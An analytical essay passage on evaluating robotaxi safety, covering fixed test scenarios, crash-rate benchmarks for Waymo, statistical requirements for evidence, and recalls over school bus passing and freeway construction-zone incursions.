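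Another weakness of a fixed list is that developers can tune a car to it. Suppose an approval test includes a white van with a child-sized mannequin behind it. A developer could train the car until it slows for white vans on that track, but it might still drive at 30 mph past a row of bins that could also hide a child. This can happen without cheating, because engineers who fix each failure and rerun the test will gradually fit the software to the tests.

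An assessor can keep some cases secret and draw new ones each time. If a car tuned to the known cases passes all of them but fails 10% of new ones, it has a 96% chance of failing at least one of 30 new cases. If it fails only 1% of new ones, that chance falls to 26%. Kusano and colleagues reasonably prefer a fixed set for development, because it lets them compare one release with the next. An approval authority has less need for that comparison and could change its cases every time.

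### Why a driving test does not transfer

An earlier version of the Michigan work, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), called its set of scenarios a "Driver Licensing Test". The 2026 version drops the name but keeps the comparison to a licensing test. The test has 14 parts, including cut-ins, left turns, roundabouts and pedestrians, and Autoware passed six of them.

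Two of the results show a limit to comparing an automated car with a learner driver. Autoware had no collisions with pedestrians at a marked crossing in 50 cases, each run three times. When the pedestrian crossed elsewhere, it hit them 79% of the time. The second set of cases may have given the car less warning, so the road markings may not explain the whole difference. Still, a learner who stopped perfectly at every marked crossing would be very unlikely to hit most of the people who crossed elsewhere.

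Examiners can rely on a short driving test for people because a candidate has walked along roads since childhood, knows that people are unpredictable and easily injured, and doesn't want to hurt anybody or die. Autoware has no such experience, knowledge or motives, and it can have one driving skill without the others that usually accompany it in a person.

Driving examiners' standards apply to automated cars better than the short driving test does, and British and Dutch authorities already draw on them. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe related research in which expert assessors rate people's driving and researchers turn the ratings into acceptable ranges for quantities such as following distance. So far the research covers only following distance on motorways, and extending it to other situations and countries would take a lot of work. If track tests were marked this way, a car could fail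 for braking violently when another vehicle merged gently in front of it. It could also be marked on how fast it approached a parked van, even if no mannequin stepped out.

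## What crash rates on public roads show

Crash counts from public roads avoid most of the doubts about simulation, because the other drivers, the brakes and the weather are real. But crashes are rare, and the worst ones are so rare that a fleet has to drive a very long way before their absence is good evidence of safety.

### How many miles are enough

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, calculates how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it was safe. In the simplest case, nobody dies. After *n* miles without a death, the upper limit on the risk of a death per mile is about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, because the chance of driving that far without one, (1 − *p*)^*n*, falls to 5% when the risk per mile *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it also gave the limit for failure-free encounters at a crossing.

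In 2013, US traffic deaths occurred at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet of automated cars would have needed to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was safer. Kalra and Paddock calculated that this would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph. At the 2024 rate, which NHTSA estimates at about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, the fleet would need to drive 250 million miles without a death. Waymo (2026) reports that its cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week by June 2026. At that pace, they would cover 250 million miles in about 14 months.

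One death raises the requirement to about 395 million miles. Showing a small improvement takes far more driving. A fleet whose true death rate was 20% below the average would need to drive about 4.5 billion miles to have even a 50% chance of demonstrating the difference.

Researchers therefore mostly count injuries and airbag deployments, which are common enough to compare after a few million miles. But a fleet could have few minor injuries and still have a rare fault that kills people.

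### How researchers build a human benchmark

Researchers compare an automated fleet's crash rate with a human benchmark, which is the crash rate of human drivers. They usually calculate the benchmark from crashes in police records and miles in government traffic estimates, both of which need a lot of adjustment.

Location matters most when comparing crash rates. Suppose people have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs. If a fifth of human driving is downtown, the citywide rate is 2.8. A fleet that does four-fifths of its driving downtown should be compared with the human rate for that mix, which is 5.2. Waymo adjusts for this by weighting local crash rates by where its cars drive.

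The adjustment can change the benchmark enormously. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, whereas Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, use 1.27. Part of the gap comes from unreported crashes, for which only Waymo makes a correction. Most of the rest presumably comes from geography, because Teoh and colleagues' area also takes in Oakland and other surrounding places where Waymo's cars weren't driving. Their benchmark is probably too low for a fleet concentrated in the city. Waymo's is better matched in principle, but it depends on a model, and a difference this large deserves an outside check. (Waymo publishes the local data that such a check would need.)

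Neither benchmark accounts for the time of day. Crash rates are higher late at night, and 41% of the Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues analysed happened in the dark, compared with 27% of the human ones. If robotaxis do more of their driving at night than people do, both benchmarks are somewhat unfair to them.

Waymo corrects for unreported crashes using a national estimate that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. It divides the police count by 0.68, which raises its benchmark for injury crashes by 47%. Without this correction, its headline reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't apply the correction to crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments. It acknowledges that reporting may differ between cities.

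Researchers also have to count the same kinds of crashes for automated cars and human drivers. A federal order requires companies to report their automated vehicles' crashes to NHTSA, and until June 2025 this included almost any contact. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. People rarely call the police about collisions that minor. When NHTSA raised the reporting threshold, Waymo (2025) had to revise its method to continue the series.

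Teoh and colleagues dealt with minor crashes by reading the reports. They began with 1,692 records from all companies between July 2021 and December 2024, and had 977 incidents after removing duplicates. They then excluded events off public roads, events that weren't really crashes, and cars under manual control. For each of the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and company branding. They answered yes or maybe for 159. The test is subjective, but it avoids guessing how many crashes human drivers don't report.

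A comparison can also be misleading if the two rates use different units. In 2022 Americans had about 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A fleet's record counts its own crashed vehicles, so comparing it with the first figure overstates the fleet's crash rate relative to human drivers by a factor of about 1.8.

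Even when all this is right, the comparison leaves out some crashes. Waymo counts only those in which something touches its car, because police records work the same way. If a robotaxi stops abruptly and two cars behind it collide with each other, the crash isn't counted.

### Waymo's record to June 2026

Waymo reports 271.3 million rider-only miles through the end of June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table compares the number of crashes over those miles, regardless of fault, with the number expected of average drivers over the same distance.

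| Worst outcome | Waymo | Expected | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals treat the expected numbers as exact, so they allow for chance but not for a badly chosen benchmark. Chance no longer plausibly explains any of the three results, although the serious-injury figure is based on only three crashes.

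The injury crashes differ a lot by type:

| Type of injury crash | Waymo | Expected | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at a junction | 15 | 404 | 96% |
| Single vehicle | 2 | 72 | 97% |
| Pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 82% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 88 | 169 | 48% |

Fewer crashes at junctions account for almost half of the total reduction. Front-to-rear crashes, where the improvement is smallest, make up nearly half of the injury crashes that Waymo's cars still have.

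The peer-reviewed version of this work covers 56.7 million miles. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, compared 11 types of crash and also found the largest reduction at junctions. They work for Waymo, which supplied the mileage. Peer reviewers can find errors in a method, but they don't normally check a company's mileage records.

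### Insurance claims and outside studies

The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo used a different measure, liability claims by other people. A claim doesn't require a police report, and it usually means that somebody thinks the insured driver was at fault. Waymo's cars had nine property-damage claims and two bodily-injury claims in 25.3 million miles, rates 88% and 92% lower than those of human drivers in the same areas. Compared with drivers of recent cars, which have better safety features, the rates were 86% and 90% lower.

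There were two injury claims where about 25 were expected, which is consistent with a reduction of anywhere from 71% to 99%. Claims also depend on how people behave after a crash, since they might be keener to claim against a rich company or might give up sooner when there is no driver to argue with. The agreement with the police data is still reassuring because the two measures have different weaknesses.

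The best check by people outside Waymo is a preprint funded by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. Teoh and colleagues found 64 crashes in 50 million driverless Waymo miles, where human drivers would have had about 203. That is 68% fewer (interval 60% to 75%). For crashes with a known injury, the reduction was 81%.

The result was 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 3% more in Austin. The Austin figure is almost meaningless because it is based on two crashes in about half a million miles. The San Francisco figure is based on 25 crashes, and the true reduction could be anywhere from almost none to more than half. San Francisco's low benchmark may explain some of the difference from Waymo's own results.

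The study isn't fully independent of Waymo, which supplied the mileage and wrote the crash reports. Two of the researchers had also earlier helped write a checklist for such studies with Waymo staff. But if Waymo had overstated its mileage by 10%, its 82% reduction in injury crashes would fall only to 80%.

The same method can also be used to identify a poor performer. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 crashes by driverless Cruise cars that people might have reported to the police. Over roughly 5 million driverless miles, that is about 8 per million, more than three times the human benchmark for San Francisco, where most of the crashes happened. The mileage is a round number and Cruise drove in difficult areas, but Waymo's rate in that city was 1.56 per million. Chen and Shladover's *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) also found a higher crash rate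 for Cruise than for Waymo. Waymo's results are therefore poor evidence about robotaxis in general.

### Cars with nobody inside

A robotaxi on its way to collect a passenger has nobody inside who could get hurt, so its crash is less likely to count as an injury crash than an identical one involving a human-driven car, which always has at least a driver in it.

In Teoh and colleagues' sample, 31 of the 64 cars were empty. Of the empty cars, 81% were in crashes that only damaged property, compared with 55% of the occupied cars. If the empty cars' crashes had caused injuries as often as the occupied cars' crashes did, there would have been about 29 injury crashes instead of 21. Increasing Waymo's latest crash figures by the same proportion would lower its 82% reduction to about 75%.

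*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a single-author preprint that names no funder, uses public data to examine the same problem across all the companies that report to NHTSA. It compares the mix of crashes instead of their rate, so it doesn't need mileage. Among the more severe crashes, 66% of the human ones caused an injury, compared with 28% of the driverless ones. The share was 44% for driverless cars with passengers, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap.

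Jang also found that crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, between 0.23 and 0.46 times as large. For single-vehicle crashes, the range was 0.19 to 0.56. Both types are among those that fell most in Waymo's figures. But these shares can't show whether a fleet crashes less, because doubling the number of crashes of every type would leave them unchanged.

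Waymo has good evidence that empty cars don't explain its whole result. Airbags deploy whether or not anybody is in the car, and airbag crashes fell by 82% too. The injury counts also include people outside the car.

Having fewer people exposed to crashes is a benefit as well as a statistical problem, but empty driving adds traffic. If a robotaxi drives four empty miles for every six with a passenger, its injury crashes per passenger-carrying mile are 1.67 times its rate per mile overall. It then has 70% fewer injury crashes than somebody driving their own car those six miles, rather than 82% fewer. Waymo says it would have to increase total driving by over 80% to cause a net increase in crashes, which understates its case. At 18% of the human injury-crash rate, its cars could drive more than five miles for every human mile they replaced before injury crashes increased.

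### From an average driver to a careful one

All of these studies compare the cars with average drivers, not with the careful and competent driver of the British and UN standards. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for attentive or sober drivers because nobody knows how many miles they cover. Removing drunk drivers' crashes from the benchmark but not their miles would make everyone else look safer than they are.

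It is still possible to see how much the choice matters. If careful drivers crash at *c* times the average rate, a reduction of *r* from the average becomes

1 − (1 − *r*)/*c*

If careful drivers have half the average rate of both injury and serious-injury crashes, Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes becomes 64% when compared with them (1 − 0.18/0.5), and its 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes becomes 90%. Careful drivers would match Waymo's cars on injury crashes only if their rate were 82% below the average.

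The figure of half is an assumption, but it has some basis, because other people will sometimes hit even a careful driver. Suppose that one driver causes each crash. Teoh and colleagues counted human crashes by the number of vehicles involved. Based on their count, a driver who never caused a crash, but avoided none of those that others caused, would still have about 46% of the average crash rate. A careful driver avoids some of those too, so their true rate could be lower.

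Waymo's cars look less impressive in front-to-rear crashes when compared with this blameless driver. The benchmark predicts 169 such crashes with an injury. In a two-car crash only one car runs into the other, so a driver who never ran into anybody would have about half as many, or 85. Waymo had 88, probably including a few in which its car hit somebody else. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars were the rear car in two of 15 two-vehicle front-to-rear crashes. At that ratio, other drivers would have hit them in about 76 of the 88, only about 10% less often than they hit the average driver.

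Teoh and colleagues' own estimate is more favourable, with 40% fewer crashes in which another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind, but it is based on 13 crashes and its uncertainty interval includes zero difference. Crash counts also can't show whether a robotaxi was hit from behind because it drove badly, by braking unexpectedly, or because it was waiting patiently at a junction.

The evidence is much stronger on how rarely Waymo's cars cause crashes, which is the comparison closest to what the law means by careful driving. Teoh and colleagues judged that the car was the main contributor in five of the 64 crashes, and perhaps in another five, which is at most 0.2 per million miles. If one driver causes each crash, average drivers cause about 2.2 per million miles.

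The companies write the crash reports, which weakens this evidence. Jang used a language model to code the reports and checked its coding against NHTSA's separate record of where each vehicle made contact. That record showed the automated vehicle hitting the other one in 26 crashes, but the model coded only seven of them that way, apparently because it followed the company's wording. Human readers may be harder to mislead, but they relied on the same kind of text.

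If a sceptic dropped the correction for unreported crashes, treated empty cars as if they had passengers, and assumed that careful drivers crash at half the average rate, Waymo's 82% reduction would shrink to about 27%. That combination is harsh, since some injury crashes certainly go unreported. Even then, it's hard to explain away the whole reduction without an extreme assumption about either the streets or the careful driver.

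### Freeways and deaths

Waymo's benchmark covers surface streets only. The company says it has limited freeway mileage and leaves freeways out of the analysis, but it doesn't state outright whether the 271.3 million miles exclude them. If they include some, the number of expected crashes is too high. Even if 10% of the miles were on freeways and produced no crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would fall only to 80%. Teoh and colleagues avoided this problem because Waymo's driverless cars weren't using freeways during their study period. More importantly, Waymo's results are not evidence about freeway driving, which California barred in November.

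Fatal crash rates are harder to compare. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles. In the same places, human-driven vehicles had 4,895 fatal crash involvements in 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million. This is higher than the national death rate partly because it counts every vehicle in a crash. At that rate, average human drivers would expect 1.1 involvements in 50 million miles and have a 33% chance of none, so the absence of fatal crashes in that study shows very little about whether Waymo's risk is lower.

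Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately, because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result. Its three crashes with a serious injury or worse include any fatal ones, except those for which it couldn't get a police report. If all three were fatal, the 95% upper bound on the rate would be 2.9 per 100 million miles, which doesn't rule out a rate as high as the human one. But at the human rate from the IIHS study, 271.3 million miles should include about six fatal crashes. Publishing the number would be useful, because a count of zero or one would be significantly below the human average, though two or three would not.

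### New software and new cities

A software update can change the driving of a whole fleet overnight, while a person's driving changes slowly. Waymo's total combines every software release since the service began, but it is weighted toward recent ones because more than 80% of the miles came after 2024.

The results have been fairly steady. Kusano and colleagues found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles in Waymo's first 7.1 million miles, 85% below the benchmark of 2.80, though this was based on only about three crashes. Subtracting Waymo's totals through March 2026 from those through June gives roughly 28 injury crashes in the second quarter, 83% fewer than the roughly 162 expected at the benchmark rate.

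A running total can hide a bad update. Suppose a new release doubles the rate of injury crashes and runs for four weeks, or 16 million miles. The fleet would have about 22 injury crashes instead of 11. An engineer who looked at those weeks alone would probably notice, but the published reduction would only fall from 82% to 81%. Serious-injury crashes would be too rare to reveal the problem, with about 0.2 expected in four weeks at the old rate and 0.4 at the new one. Fleet statistics can therefore confirm that a release was safe only after it has been deployed, so they can't justify deploying it.

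New cities raise a similar problem. By the end of March, Waymo's cars had driven 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, with 86% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark and no serious-injury crashes. The injury result is good evidence about Atlanta, but the serious-injury result is not yet, because average drivers would be expected to have only 1.2 such crashes over that distance and would have a 30% chance of having none.

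To decide how far to trust a place's own record, insurers give it a weight between 0 and 1 that grows with the amount of experience there. The rest of the weight goes to the average across all places. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) applied a version of this method to 648 Waymo crashes in four metropolitan areas. The cities' own records got weights of only 0.12 to 0.46. With a weight of 0.3, a city with 0.5 crashes per million miles in a fleet that averages 0.7 would get an estimate of about 0.64.

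The estimate for a city with no record of its own comes entirely from other cities. Jang tried to improve such estimates by giving more weight to cities with similar roads and traffic. This is reasonable, but a power analysis suggested that the benefit would be detectable only with about 12 cities. Waymo's public comparison covers five areas, all with little or no snow. Its service had reached 15 cities by late 2026, so for many of them the claim that its cars crash less often than local drivers is still a forecast. Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan, whom Waymo quotes, thinks the consistency across locations supports the conclusions, and that consistency does make the forecast more credible.

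### What other operators disclose

According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo is the only company that publishes its driverless mileage. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for any other company.

Zoox, which Amazon owns, had 53 crashes in Teoh and colleagues' sample, ten of which people might have reported to the police. Some of its cars had safety drivers, and the count can't be judged without mileage, since ten crashes would be a good record over 50 million miles but a terrible one over 500,000. Jang's method can include Zoox and the other companies, but it shows only the mix of crash types. Automated vehicles were still much less likely to run into the car ahead than to be hit from behind when the largest operator was left out, although the estimate was very uncertain.

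Tesla also has to report its robotaxi crashes to NHTSA. Its crash figures for supervised driving don't show how often its cars would crash without a driver, and a small driverless fleet can't produce a useful rate quickly. Suppose Tesla's five cars in Miami each drove 100 miles a day for a year. Based on Waymo's overall benchmark, average drivers would have about 0.7 injury crashes over that distance. Even if the cars were only as safe as average drivers, they would have about a 50% chance of finishing the year without an injury crash.

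The American reporting order doesn't cover driving in China or Dubai, and none of these comparisons includes Baidu's Apollo Go or Pony.ai. Pony.ai publishes the size of its fleet, but an independent researcher would also need to know where those cars drove, how far they went without a human at the wheel, and what they hit. Teoh and colleagues recommend that American regulators require companies to report mileage by month and location, and to list supervised driving separately. The companies already have these numbers, so reporting them would cost very little.

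## Failures that recur after a fix

Crash rates don't count cases where a car illegally passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. By 5 December 2025, school officials knew of 20 cases of Waymo cars doing this in Austin and six in Atlanta, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*. Waymo cars committed more violations after the company corrected their software. In 2026, they also began driving into closed freeway lanes again after a recall meant to prevent it.

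### School buses

Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road.

The fault came from a feature meant to keep Waymo's cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account, a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a Waymo car stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the way while the stop arm was still out. The feature had been in the software before August without causing this.

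The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. In the first case Waymo knows of, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on. Engineers found the cause in October, and Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The recall it filed in December was a formal notice about software it had already replaced. Waymo counted 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions.

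Austin's school district had documented 19 violations by late November, including one in which a student was still in the road, according to KIOS's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). Waymo's 12 citations cover only the behaviour it had diagnosed, so some of the other violations may have had different causes.

*Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reports that the district told NHTSA five of the incidents happened in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Some of the cars involved may not have had the update yet, since it took 12 days to reach the whole fleet. But a district official told CBS News that a 20th citation came after Waymo said it had fixed the fault.

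On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin passed another bus after a remote assistant wrongly told it that the bus's signals weren't active. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the car was the first vehicle to stop. Four human drivers passed the bus while the Waymo waited, and another followed the Waymo past. The November update corrected the car's tendency to drive off by itself, so it could not have prevented a violation that began with a remote assistant's mistake.

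On 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether the recall remedy was adequate. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the agency found "a majority of incidents" came after the remedy date. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports Waymo's response that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

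Both statements can be true if most of the later violations happened between November 2025 and March 2026. Waymo's reply is also decent evidence of improvement. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars in Austin averaged 1.5 violations a week, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses*. If there were about 20 weeks of school between the end of March and early November, that rate would have produced about 30 violations, and chance can't plausibly explain a drop to none.

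But the cars could have committed violations without being cited. The first known case, in September 2025, led to no citation, and police can act on a violation only if somebody records it. The cars may also have met fewer buses if Waymo changed their routes or hours. If the cars did improve after March, later changes may be the reason, since the November 2025 update had not stopped the violations.

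### Freeway construction zones

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone. Five more did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to make its cars better at detecting closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The recall Waymo filed in June was therefore its second attempt at a remedy.

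Elliot Slade and his fiancée were in a car that drove through a construction zone in May. He told reporters that the car sped up with police in the distance and that he thought they were going to die, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

According to NHTSA's recall report, the software put avoiding other freeway hazards ahead of staying out of the construction zone "and/or" didn't recognise the zone. Fixing the first fault would need different priorities and fixing the second would need better perception, but the "and/or" leaves it unclear how many of the 13 cars had each.

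The remedy covered both by improving recognition of construction zones, giving them more weight against other hazards, and making cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. The wider return to freeways came in late July (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*).

AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, which summarises Waymo's later filing, reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November. They included the three cars on US Route 101 on 5 November. The next day, another car tried to pass the police traffic break on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down, as Potter describes.

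California's Department of Motor Vehicles issued its freeway ban on 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". It noted that the latest incidents came after an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrective actions. The ban has no end date. Before it can be lifted, Waymo has to provide evidence that its driverless cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road, according to CBS News. In WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), Koopman said the order was firmer than regulators' earlier actions, "which is a good thing".

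On 19 November, Waymo filed the two recalls on closed lanes and manual traffic control. They cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo was still working on the closed-lane remedy the next day (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*).

The other recall followed a crash on 8 May. According to AutoSpies, an officer directing traffic signalled the car to stop, and it did. When passing vehicles blocked its view of the officer, it moved off and hit a vehicle that came out from behind an obstruction. A careful driver would have remembered the instruction. Waymo finished updating the fleet for this fault on 6 November, the day of the incident on Interstate 280.

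It is hard to tell whether the June remedy reduced the risk from closed lanes. Waymo's filings list 13 incidents over 38 days in spring and 11 over 40 days in autumn. But Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the spring, and by autumn it had a larger fleet and had added Austin to its freeway service. An outsider can't calculate how often the cars failed without knowing how many closures they handled correctly in each period.

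### How a low crash rate can hide a fault

Waymo says that none of the school bus violations in the first recall and none of the closed-lane incidents caused a collision, so they can't have changed its reported 82% reduction in injury crashes.

Waymo points out that its cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. This is a reasonable argument that each violation was less dangerous than the same one by a distracted human. The absence of collisions adds little support, because even with none in 26 violations, the 95% upper limit on the chance of a collision is about 11% per violation.

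Even a serious risk might not show up in the crash figures. If one bus violation in 1,000 ended with the car hitting a child, 1.5 violations a week over a 36-week school year would lead to one such collision in Austin about every 18 years. Waymo's count of pedestrian injury crashes is so far below the human benchmark that an occasional extra crash would barely change the comparison.

Other people can also prevent the harm. On Interstate 280, the officer kept the car away from whatever lay beyond the traffic break. Construction workers may jump out of the way, and a child who has learned to look both ways may wait. Crash statistics don't show whether the car or someone else prevented a crash.

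A CNN analysis in June 2026 found hundreds of alleged incidents in which robotaxis made dangerous manoeuvres or struggled with obstacles, including some where they came within inches of pedestrians crossing lawfully. Waymo called some of the issues raised largely isolated and said the overwhelming majority of rides were uneventful, according to Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. At half a million rides a week, there can easily be hundreds of incidents even if a large majority of rides are uneventful. Reported incidents can help identify kinds of failure, but they can't give a rate, because people mostly report the rides that go wrong.

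Waymo also claimed that its November 2025 update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. This may be true, since five human drivers passed the bus on 12 January. But all five were breaking the law, and doing better than they did is not enough to meet the careful and competent standard, because a careful driver would have stopped and stayed stopped.

### Measuring care without crashes

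A direct measure is the number of violations per encounter. If cars in a city commit 1.5 violations a week and meet 1,000 stopped buses, they fail about once in 670 encounters. If they meet 100,000, they fail about once in 67,000. The school district can count violations, but only Waymo is likely to know how often its cars met a bus and behaved properly.

The recall report doesn't give the number of school bus encounters, but NHTSA asked Waymo for it in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), along with safety metrics and test results. NHTSA also defined the violation more broadly than the recall did, including passing a bus that is just starting to extend its stop arm or is finishing loading. The definition affects the rate, so a company should settle the definition before counting violations.

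Near misses help show how dangerous each violation was. An analyst can measure the time between a child leaving the car's path and the car reaching the same spot. A gap of ten seconds may mean the car broke the law but posed little immediate danger, while a gap of half a second means a child who hesitated would have been hit. Near misses are also more common than crashes, so a change in their rate shows up sooner.

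An analyst could identify harm that other people prevented by replaying an incident in simulation without their reaction. For the Interstate 280 incident, the analyst would keep the patrol car on its course and see how far the automated car continued. The result depends on assumptions about what everyone else would have done, but it at least separates the car's own caution from the officer's.

These measures depend on someone reporting the events. The federal reporting order covers crashes, and NHTSA opened its school bus investigation because of a media report. Austin's school buses have cameras that record vehicles passing them, but a closed ramp at night may have no camera and nobody to complain. A count based on outside reports will therefore overrepresent the failures that are easiest to see.

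For the June recall, NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) requires eight quarterly reports and then three annual ones. Such reports usually track how many vehicles have received a remedy, which is useful when thousands of owners have to visit a garage. But Waymo owns its fleet and can update it in two weeks, so a high completion rate is almost no evidence that the remedy works. Regulators would learn more from violations per encounter, listed by city and software release. The UN rules already require vehicles to be monitored and safety-relevant events to be reported, which could provide a basis for such reporting if authorities count violations without a collision as relevant.

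### How many buses a car has to stop for

If a company's cars go through about 3/*p* encounters without a violation, the company can be 95% confident that their violation rate is below *p* per encounter (the rule of three). If there is one violation, it needs about 4.7/*p* encounters.

In the table's illustrative example, 200 cars in one city each meet a stopped bus once every school day, which makes 1,000 encounters a week.

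| Rate to rule out | Encounters with no violation | Encounters with one violation | Time needed with no violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 3 school weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 30 school weeks |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 | More than 8 school years |

A national fleet of 3,000 cars that met buses equally often would reach 300,000 encounters in 20 school weeks. Waymo could therefore produce strong evidence fairly quickly if it counted every encounter. The count would need to include buses that the software failed to recognise, so it should be checked against an independent source such as the buses' own cameras.

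The calculation also assumes that encounters are independent, but the freeway incidents suggest they are not. The 13 spring incidents happened on only three days. If one car mishandles a closure, every other car that arrives may mishandle it too, because they run the same software. If cars came to closures in groups of seven and every car in a group behaved the same way, 30,000 successful encounters would amount to only about 4,300 independent tests. The upper limit would then be about one failure in 1,400 instead of one in 10,000.

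A low average failure rate can also hide a fault with a specific trigger. The school bus fault occurred only when the software classed the car as blocking another vehicle. If that happens in one encounter out of 50, only 60 of 3,000 encounters could reveal the fault. Even if all 60 go well, the car might still fail in up to 5% of encounters with the trigger. In a new city with narrow streets, where the trigger occurs in one encounter out of five, the overall failure rate could be as high as one in 100.

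Each new release also weakens the earlier evidence, because a change in one part of the software can cause problems in another, as happened with the August 2025 release. If releases come every few weeks, none will be in use long enough to complete a 30-week count.

Engineers need *regression tests*, which check that a new release can still do what earlier ones did. After a school bus violation, they can rebuild the scene in simulation and run the old software in it. If the old software doesn't fail, the simulation has left out something important, and a pass by the new software is little evidence that the fix works. Once the test reproduces the failure, engineers can vary the bus's position, the number of lanes and the length of the wait, then run the whole set before every release.

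The set should include situations that the cars already handle well. A test in which a car waits behind a bus could have caught the new fault before it reached the road, though such a test might have seemed unnecessary before August 2025. The set should also simulate wrong answers from remote assistants. For example, a test could check whether a car that has detected an extended stop arm stays stopped when an assistant tells it that the signals are off.

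Passing these tests shows that a particular fault probably hasn't returned, but it is weaker evidence about related faults. A test built from the Phoenix incidents would have contained ramp closure signs, but the cars in the Bay Area entered between cones. To be convincing, a fix would need to pass tests on closures its developers hadn't seen, and the cars would then need to encounter enough closures on the road to put a limit on the failure rate.

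### One driver's habit and a whole fleet's

A driver who passes a stopped school bus may be fined, pay more for insurance and feel ashamed. These consequences correct one driver at a time and often don't work, since some people keep getting tickets for years. Ticketing an automated car corrects nothing until engineers change its software, but the change can then reach every car. Waymo updated more than 3,000 vehicles in 12 days, far faster than police could reform 3,000 drivers. The August software release had spread the fault through the fleet in the same way.

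Which penalty works depends on whether a few drivers commit the violations or all drivers commit them equally. Suppose 30 out of 3,000 human drivers pass half of the buses they meet, and the other 2,970 always stop. If they all meet buses equally often, the overall violation rate is 0.5%, and banning those 30 drivers would eliminate it. A fleet of 3,000 identical cars could have the same rate, but banning 30 of them would remove only 1% of the violations. For the fleet, the penalty has to apply to the software, or to where and when it drives.

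California adopted rules in April 2026 that let the DMV restrict part of a driverless service and let police cite the company for traffic violations, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). A restriction works before anyone understands the fault. The freeway ban prevents driverless incursions immediately, but it gives no evidence about whether the next remedy will work.

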